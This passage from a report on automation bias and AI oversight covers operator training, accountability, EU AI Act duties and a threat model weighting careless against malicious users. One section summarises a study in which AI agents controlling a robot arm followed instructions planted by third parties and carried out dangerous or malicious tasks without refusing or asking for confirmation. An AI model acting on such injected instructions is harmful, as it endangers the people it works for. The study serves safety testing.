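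A second experiment in the report tested three kinds of instruction on 144 students. The aid gave six wrong recommendations, and the students knew that the gauges and map on the same screen were always right.

| Instruction before the task | Wrong recommendations followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid against the other displays | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid against the other displays | 3.31 |
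| People tend to over-rely on such aids, in these two ways, so you must check | 2.59 |

Only the explanation of automation bias made a significant difference. Ordering people to check did not, and neither did showing the word "Verify" beside every recommendation. This casts doubt on policies like the Marine Corps', which order users to verify AI output. But even the students who heard the explanation followed 43% of the wrong recommendations, and they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else.

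*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, a small 2008 experiment by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, found that practice with failures did reduce those omission errors. Twenty-three engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an automated aid that raised an alarm when a fault occurred, diagnosed it and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. For about half of them, the aid also failed to raise the alarm for two of the ten faults during training, and the researchers made sure those students knew which faults they had missed.

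Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled 11 of the 14 faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

| Error in the test | Students who had only heard about failures | Students who had experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
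| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

The training made students check the system more often when the aid reported nothing, but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the other students did. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, students who had seen the aid make false diagnoses later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when the aid reported nothing. Bahner and colleagues conclude that people judge each function of a tool separately. If radiologists do the same, practising only on false alarms would not prepare them for the cancers that the AI leaves unmarked.

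About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had checked all the information needed to reject it. More checking would not have helped them. They may have needed practice in interpreting the readings, or they may have understood the readings but trusted the aid more.

The second row of the table is the best argument for this training. Students who had only heard about failures did almost as well as the others after the aid had actually failed them once, so the warning alone had not been enough. In a hospital, that first failure could kill a patient, which is why it is better for staff to experience it in a simulator.

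It is unclear how long the effect of the training lasts. The students took the test on the same day as the training, and a radiologist may go months without noticing an AI error. Exposure to errors also does not always work, since three wrong suggestions at the start did not make Beck's participants more vigilant. People cannot learn from errors they do not notice, so the feedback in the spacecraft experiment may have been essential.

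Updates can also make training obsolete. Kahn and colleagues describe how Boeing added software to the 737 Max that helped stabilise the aircraft, without properly explaining the change to pilots. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. This software helped control the aircraft rather than advising the crew, but updates to decision-support tools raise the same problem. The Pentagon's 30-day target for deploying new AI models would leave little time to build practice cases around each model's weaknesses.

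### Holding people accountable

Holding staff responsible for the result can give them a reason to use what they have learned. This reduced errors in a flight-simulation experiment that Skitka's group published in 2000.

*Automation Bias*, a late-1990s experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in simulated flights. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more, whether or not the experimenters had made them accountable. One explanation is that professionals already feel responsible for their aircraft, so an experimenter's instruction adds little. Conscientious pilots may also be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, in which case making other pilots feel accountable might not make them check more.

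What an employer measures probably matters as much as whether it holds people accountable, as with the volume targets for Robodebt staff. Penalties can also encourage operators to accept the tool's recommendations. If operators have to justify overriding a recommendation but never accepting one, accepting is safer for them, as it was for the Canadian judges and lawyers who used risk scores to protect themselves. An employer could remove this incentive by asking operators to explain a random sample of both acceptances and overrides.

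### A second reviewer and more time

Skitka tested whether a second person reduces errors by having a pilot and a co-pilot run half of the students' flights. These crews did not make significantly fewer commission errors than people working alone, and they missed just as many unannounced events. Single pilots and crews together averaged 3.25 commission errors out of six. If two people with that error rate had checked each recommendation independently, both would have missed only about 1.8 errors.

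The co-pilots were not independent reviewers, however. They saw the same screen and recommendation as the pilot while also having 75 multiplication problems to work through. Many real second reviewers are in a similar position, because they have their own work and can see that a colleague has already approved the case.

A better arrangement is for the second person to decide before seeing either the AI's answer or the colleague's. This means doing the whole task twice, but an organisation can reserve it for the most dangerous decisions. In face matching, a specialist examiner would probably be more useful for this role than a second untested officer.

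The evidence on workload and time pressure is mixed. Interruptions and harder tasks did not increase automation bias in the prescribing experiment, and time pressure made the pathologists' errors larger but no more frequent. In the aircraft experiment, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch after AI advice in the harder rounds, where they had three seconds less and could see less of the aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn always put those rounds last, so tiredness may also have contributed.

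These experiments compared modest differences in pressure, so they do not show that people can review cases properly at any speed. If a proper check takes four minutes, someone who reviews cases for seven hours can check 105. If the employer sends 300, at least 195 will get a hurried check or none, however well trained the reviewer is. Reviewers need enough time to look for contrary evidence, though having it does not guarantee that they will look.

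### Army and Navy rules for similar weapons

Kahn and colleagues compare two US services that developed different habits for using similar technology. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis both track aircraft and missiles by radar, and can fire at a threat either automatically or only when a person decides to.

| | Army: Patriot | Navy: Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Automatic engagement, in guidance from 2002 | Preference for human decisions |
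| Staffing and training | Critics said training relied on "rote drills" instead of judgement | Several qualified sailors help to identify each contact, and can do so manually even in automatic mode |
| Attitude to the equipment | Crews learned to trust it and react quickly | A 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might malfunction |
| Fatal mistake | Two friendly aircraft shot down in 2003 | Iranian airliner shot down in 1988 |

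The Army took this approach because a ballistic missile leaves a crew very little time and Patriot had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. But crews still habitually trusted the system even when a person had to approve each shot, as in some of the 2003 incidents.

The Navy's approach did not prevent the USS *Vincennes* from shooting down the airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the stressed crew reported a descending military one. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of bias against automation. In Crootof's account, however, the system gave the airliner a fighter jet's icon. In both accounts, the crew had correct information and failed to use it.

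The comparison is good evidence that organisations can influence how much their staff defer to a machine, but it cannot show which service's approach is safer. The Army and Navy face different threats, and nobody has published how many correct and incorrect decisions each system's crews made. The Navy manual also dates from three years after the *Vincennes* disaster and may reflect its lessons. It still required crews to assume an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and the aircraft did not identify itself correctly. Teaching people to doubt their equipment offers little protection if they must fire when they are unsure.

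### What EU law now requires

The EU's AI Act makes several of these measures legal duties, but in 2026 lawmakers weakened one and postponed others. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act on 8 July, and the changes took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

Article 4 of the Act previously required organisations that supply or use AI to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking into account what their staff already know and how they will use the system, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers justified the change by citing the burden on companies, especially small ones, and gave the European Commission and national governments the job of helping with training and examples.

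The duties on human oversight apply to "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems used in policing, employment and regulated products. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias and override the output. Article 26 requires organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The 2026 law left the wording of both articles unchanged.

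| Duty | Start date |
|---|---|
| Support for AI literacy (Article 4) | Already applies, in its weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Human oversight of listed high-risk uses, such as policing and employment | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the two later dates. The European Union may also limit the Act's oversight requirements for regulated products where other product-safety laws already offer equivalent protection. The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not apply to a tool that only selects military targets.

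Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, requiring at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks are important, given how little the co-pilots in Skitka's experiment added. But national or EU law can exempt the police from this rule as disproportionate. Even when the rule applies, two officers who compare the same blurred photographs may make the same mistake.

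No published study has shown that complying with these duties reduces errors. The oversight duties do not apply yet, and organisations can satisfy the literacy duty without measuring whether their staff accept wrong advice less often. The Lahore physicians had 20 hours of training, probably much more than most employers will provide, and planted errors still misled them. Green proposes a stricter rule than the Act's, under which agencies would have to prove that people can oversee a tool before using it.

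Employers could start to fill this gap before 2027. An employer that plans to train all its staff could train a randomly chosen half first, then test everyone on the same cases, some with right advice and some with wrong advice. Comparing the two halves would show whether the course had worked, and repeating the test six months later, before training the other half, would show whether the effect had lasted.

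## How to weight careless and malicious users in a threat model

An employer that spends more on training its staff has less to spend on keeping attackers out, so it needs a way to compare the two dangers. People who put malicious users first usually point to how much damage one attacker could do, while people who want equal weight for ordinary operators point to how many of them there are. Both considerations fit into one calculation, done separately for each class of user:

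expected harm = users × consequential uses per user × chance of a harmful act × chance that downstream checks miss it × severity

### The calculation

- **Users** are the people in the class who have access to the tool during the year.
- **Consequential uses** are those that could lead to serious harm. Asking a chatbot what a ship is carrying may count, but asking it to shorten an email doesn't. For malicious users, these are attempts to cause harm.
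- **The chance of a harmful act** is, for an ordinary operator, the chance that the tool errs and the operator acts on the error or overlooks what the tool missed. For a malicious user, it is the chance that an attempt produces something workable.
- **The chance that downstream checks miss it** is the share of harmful acts that no later review stops in time.
- **Severity** is the average harm done by the acts that get through, in a unit that applies to both classes, such as deaths or dollars.

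All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Ordinary operators | Malicious users |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100,000 | 100 |
| Consequential uses per user per year | 200 | 5 |
| Chance of a harmful act | 0.1% | 20% |
| Chance that checks miss it | 1% | 50% |
| Severity | 1 | 10 |
| Expected harm per year | 200 | 500 |

The ordinary operators make 20,000 serious errors a year, of which 200 get past the checks. The malicious users make 500 attempts, of which 100 are workable and 50 get past the checks. Each of those 50 does ten times as much harm as an operator's error, so the malicious users do more harm in total.

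If the checks catch 97% of honest errors instead of 99%, three times as many get through, and the operators' figure rises to 600, above the figure for malicious users. The two are equal at a catch rate of 97.5%. An organisation that knows only that its reviewers catch nearly all honest errors can't tell which class is the greater danger.

### Which terms the evidence constrains

Employers can count their ordinary operators from access logs, though they also need to know how many of those operators make consequential decisions. Nobody has a comparable count of malicious users. Passwork, a software vendor, reports that Anthropic gave Verizon's researchers data on 793 "threat actors" it had flagged between March 2025 and February 2026. That figure is a minimum because it leaves out anyone who escaped notice or used another company's model.

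For ordinary operators, the chance of a harmful act is the tool's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that people accept. If a tool makes a serious error in one use out of 500 and people accept half of those errors, the chance is one in 1,000. The experiments mainly help estimate the share of errors that people accept. People in the ear study abandoned right answers about half the time after wrong advice, although the senior radiology residents were hardly misled. The tool's error rate in daily work is often much less certain, as hospitals discovered with the sepsis alert.

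The catch rate has the weakest evidence, although it can determine whether careless or malicious users rank higher. Most of the experiments end when the participant makes a decision, so they can't show how often a pharmacist or a commanding officer would have stopped a harmful one.

An employer could estimate its own catch rate by inserting known errors into a practice version of its review process. This would work better than re-examining a random sample of past cases, because in the example only one use in 100,000 leads to an error that gets through, so even a large sample might contain none. With 100 inserted errors, reviewers would miss about one at a 99% catch rate and three at 97%, which is too small a difference to be sure of. With 1,000, they would miss about 10 at 99% and 30 at 97%. The inserted errors would have to be as hard to spot as real ones, or the estimate would be too high.

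Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried a similar calculation for attackers in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which models nine kinds of cyberattack. They calculated the total risk from each kind by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the total risk.

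For one model, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would change each term, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. Their estimates differed far more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. One reason is that a probability can't exceed 100%, whereas an estimate of the number of attackers could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions yet.

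Ranges show the uncertainty in these estimates better than single figures. Suppose the checks catch between 95% and 99.9% of honest errors, and there are between 10 and 1,000 malicious users. With the other numbers unchanged, ordinary operators do between 20 and 1,000 units of harm, and malicious users do between 50 and 5,000. Malicious users look more dangerous overall, but the ranges overlap so much that either group could do more harm.

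The calculation also counts harm that people do with the tool but would have done without it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion paper to the cyberattack study, recommends first estimating the risk with little or no AI. Estimates for ordinary operators need the same baseline, because a tool that leads to 200 uncaught errors may also have prevented 1,000.

### Rare, extreme losses

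An average severity of 10 could mean that each of the 50 successful attacks does ten units of harm, or that 49 do one unit each and the last does 451. In the second case, someone who had seen only the first 49 would think malicious users were a minor problem.

The worst losses may not appear in the records. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year of an attack that does 100,000 units of harm. This risk adds 1,000 units to the expected annual harm, twice as much as all the other attacks together, yet there is a 90% chance that ten years of records would contain no such attack. This possibility is the best argument for the developers' frameworks, which focus on catastrophic misuse even though little of it has happened.

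The same reasoning applies to honest mistakes. If one uncaught error in 20,000 started a conflict that did 100,000 units of harm, the 200 uncaught errors a year would also create a 1% annual chance of catastrophe and add 1,000 units of expected harm a year. The false report about the Chinese ship makes it plausible that an error could start a conflict, but we can't tell from one near miss whether the rate is one in 20,000 or one in 20 million.

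These probabilities are mostly judgement, and a small change in them can outweigh everything an organisation has measured, so listing the extreme cases separately is better than adding them to the average. Listing them separately also allows people to give a catastrophe extra weight. In the average, 1,000 accidents with one death each count the same as one accident with 1,000 deaths, but a hospital system or a government might recover much more easily from the 1,000 smaller accidents.

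### Errors that come together

Multiplying averages gives the right answer only if the terms are unrelated, and in practice the most severe errors may be the hardest to catch, because severe cases are often urgent. Suppose that 19,000 of the operators' 20,000 errors have a severity of 0.5 and the other 1,000 have a severity of 10.5, so the average is still 1. If the checks miss 95 of the minor errors and 105 of the severe ones, they still miss 1% overall, but the expected harm is 1,150 units instead of 200. An organisation that rushes its most dangerous decisions, as the US military reportedly did at Minab, should calculate the expected harm from those decisions separately.

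A shared model can also make many operators err at once. Reviewers who can correct 100 errors a day could handle 20,000 a year, which is about 55 a day. But if a faulty update causes 1,000 errors in one day, at least 900 go uncorrected, and the annual average barely reflects the spike.

Attackers are also harder to weight because they respond to defences. Suppose a new filter cuts the share of their attempts that work from 20% to 5%. Expected harm falls from 500 units to 125 if the number of attempts stays the same, but only to 375 if the attackers triple it. They may also move to another tool, which reduces harm for the organisation but increases it for someone else. Ordinary operators can respond to safeguards too, for instance by checking less when they know a colleague will check later, but they aren't looking for ways around them.

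AI may mainly help attackers use familiar techniques more often. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, less than 2.5% of observations of AI-assisted malware involved uncommon techniques. Defenders may already know how to stop much of the rest, but more attempts still give attackers more chances to succeed.

### Attackers who work through honest staff

The calculation treats ordinary operators and malicious users as separate groups, but an attacker can work through an honest operator by planting false data or taking over a tool the operator trusts. Sun and Zhang (2026) tested all three cases in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*. They gave AI agents control of a robot arm, mostly in simulation, and set 36 tasks. In some, a well-meaning user unknowingly asked for something dangerous, such as wiping a power strip when the only cloth was wet. In others, the user wanted to cause harm,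 or a third party had hidden instructions in material the agent read for an innocent user.

| Source of the danger | Share of tasks with an unsafe result, across five model settings |
|---|---|
| Well-meaning user unaware of the danger | 71% to 100% |
| Malicious user | 50% to 100% |
| Instructions planted by a third party | 82% to 91% |

The agents never refused a task or asked for confirmation. The rates don't measure how common each danger is, because Sun and Zhang wrote every task to be hazardous. Only about eight tasks had a malicious user, and the agents acted on their own instead of advising a person. Still, the high rates for all three suggest that a developer who tests only for malicious requests would miss many unsafe results.

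An attack through an innocent user is hard to categorize. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), which classifies harm by AI agents, puts it among unintentional harms because the person running the agent meant well, but treats the outside attacker as the immediate cause. Giving such attacks their own row in the threat model avoids counting them twice. The chance of a harmful act in that row is the chance that the attacker deceives the operator or the tool, so measures that reduce over-reliance can also protect against some attackers.

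In October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to the company's account, summarised in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), they spent five months gaining access to employees' computers, including that of an engineer who thought he was applying for a job. Binance says they then used one of its internal AI tools to help take over two colleagues' systems. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, and North Korea denied it (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*).

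In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said the new thing about the hack was "not that the attacker had AI. It is that the victim did." He added that none of the other steps required an AI model. A threat model that covers only what attackers could do with their own AI would therefore leave out what they could do with the organisation's.

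The case is weaker evidence about over-reliance, because there is no public sign that the tool gave anyone wrong advice. Criminals had deceived the engineers, who meant well, and the same thing could have happened at a company with no AI.

Binance also shows that a high catch rate can be misleading. The company said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026). If the theft was the only threat that got through, Binance stopped 57 out of 58, or 98%, and still lost billions. The threats it stopped may have been much less serious, which is another reason not to judge defences by the number of attacks they stop.

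Segal also pointed out that employees who suspect a job interview was fake have a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting they looked for another job. He had no information that this happened at Binance. He suggested that organisations promise in advance not to punish people who report such a mistake. This would take little effort and could help them catch both attacks and honest errors sooner.

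### What insider-risk surveys count

Security departments have compared careless and malicious employees for years. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) points out that official US definitions of insider risk already include harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". Survey results differ on whether carelessness or malice is more common, largely because the surveys count different things.

The survey most favourable to the argument from numbers is Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), which covers 354 organisations that had at least one significant insider incident.

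| Type of incident | Average number per organisation per year | Average cost of each | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent employee | 13.8 | $747,107 | $10.3 million |
| Malicious insider | 6.3 | $742,125 | $4.7 million |
| Stolen credentials | 5.3 | $842,462 | $4.5 million |

Negligent and malicious incidents cost almost the same on average, but negligence costs more in total because it is more frequent. The size of the gap depends on how incidents are categorized. Someone who steals an employee's password is malicious, and counting credential theft with malicious insider incidents brings the malicious total to $9.2 million, close to the figure for negligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m* instead describes employees whose credentials are stolen as "outsmarted", which emphasizes the person the attacker deceived.

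Averages like these are a poor guide to extreme losses. Insider incidents at the 354 organisations together cost about $6.9 billion a year, only slightly more than the thieves took from Binance. The comparison is rough, because the survey mainly counts the cost of dealing with an incident, and about $2.85 billion of the stolen cryptocurrency had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November. Even so, including one such theft would have changed the survey's conclusion about which type of incident costs most.

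Two other reports cover data breaches in general, including attacks from outside. Verizon attributed 8% of more than 22,000 breaches to errors and 3% to people misusing their access, down from 25% and 8% in its 2024 edition. These shares may have fallen because outside attacks grew, so the drop doesn't show that employees have become more careful. IBM attributed 23% of breaches to human error and 55% to malicious attacks, according to Underhill (2026), in *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*.

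IBM's 2025 report also differs from the survey of insider incidents on cost. Breaches by malicious insiders were the most expensive kind in IBM's data, averaging $4.9 million, according to ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*. The two sets of costs aren't directly comparable, because a breach is usually more serious than an "insider incident".

All these organisations have commercial interests. The security company DTEX sponsored the Ponemon survey, and IBM and Verizon sell security services. DTEX's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks Global Report* (2026) promotes the finding that companies with an insider-risk programme avoid seven incidents and save $8.2 million. That is almost $1.2 million per incident, although the survey's average incident costs less than $800,000. The gap might arise because companies with these programmes also respond faster to other incidents, or because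 they differ in other ways from companies without them.

The surveys also mostly leave out AI-assisted operator error. They would not count a radiologist who misses a cancer because the AI did not flag it, since that is not a data breach. The closest overlap is unauthorised use of AI, which Verizon found had become the third most common non-malicious insider action in its data on leaks. That finding concerns what employees put into the tool, such as source code, rather than whether they believe its output.

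A database of AI incidents is more relevant. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) reports that malicious use accounts for over 22% of the harms recorded there, but only 4% of the risks that developers list in the documents accompanying their models. This suggests that developers pay too little attention to malicious use in these documents, although their safety frameworks give it priority. The remaining harms can't all be attributed to ordinary operators, because in some of them no operator made a decision. A public database is also more likely to include a notorious fraud than a doctor's mistake that nobody traced to AI.

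### Harm averted per dollar

Where to spend the next dollar depends on how much harm the spending would prevent, which even a perfect estimate of total harm would not show. In *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), Larry Ponemon advises organisations to prioritise negligent insiders because they cause most incidents. Negligence is a reasonable place to look for savings, but frequent incidents aren't necessarily cheap to prevent.

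The next table reuses the first example, in which ordinary operators do 200 units of harm and malicious users do 500. The costs and effects in the table are invented too.

| Safeguard | Cost | Annual harm it reduces | Harm averted per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link each claim in the tool's output to its source | $100,000 | Operators, from 200 to 160 | 40 |
| Vet users more strictly | $1 million | Malicious users, from 500 to 400 | 10 |
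| After adding the links, have a second person review every case | $5 million | Operators, from 160 to 80 | 1.6 |

The organisation should add the links first, even though ordinary operators do less harm in total. It should then vet users before paying for a second reviewer. Spending first on the most dangerous class of users can therefore be a mistake, and the best use of money can change once the cheap improvements have been made.

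A safeguard's net effect includes the benefits it takes away. Some interface changes made people reject good advice along with bad, and strict vetting can lock out people who would have used a tool well. If the vetting in the table kept out researchers whose work would have prevented 60 units of harm, it would avert only 40 units overall, or four per $100,000.

Some safeguards reduce harm from both classes of user. If an organisation requires independent evidence before any irreversible action, a reviewer may catch a false report without knowing whether an attacker planted it or a chatbot invented it. Suppose this requirement halves the share of harmful acts that get through in each class. It would avert 100 units of harm from ordinary operators and 250 from malicious users, and at $1 million it would be a much better purchase than the vetting. The organisation could justify the requirement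 without settling which class is worse.

### When equal weight is right

Giving careless and malicious users equal weight is a sensible starting point when an organisation's risk estimates for the two overlap and it has not measured how well its checks work. It should then investigate both dangers equally thoroughly, though it need not spend the same amount on safeguards against each. The case for equal weight is strongest where operators can do severe, irreversible harm with their normal authority and later reviewers rely on the same data or model. Military intelligence fits this description, since foreign governments have strong reasons to plant false information and an honest analyst's mistake can also trigger an operation.

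Equal spending is right only if the next dollar would avert about as much harm in each class, which would usually be a coincidence.

Malicious users deserve more weight when almost anyone can use a tool, the worst misuse could kill thousands of people, and someone usually corrects honest mistakes before they do much harm. A developer releasing a model that can break into well-defended computer systems may face all three conditions.

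Ordinary operators deserve more weight than attackers when few outsiders can reach a tool, an attacker would gain little from it, and staff often use it for decisions that later checks rarely correct. A hospital's sepsis alert is a plausible example. The hospital still has to protect its computers, but patients are probably in more danger from doctors who take the absence of an alert to mean there is no sepsis than from someone tampering with the system.

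One organisation may need different weights for different tasks. An army might reasonably worry most about thieves when its chatbot drafts personnel records, and about its own staff when the same chatbot summarises evidence for a strike. It would also have to redo its estimates after a major update to the chatbot.
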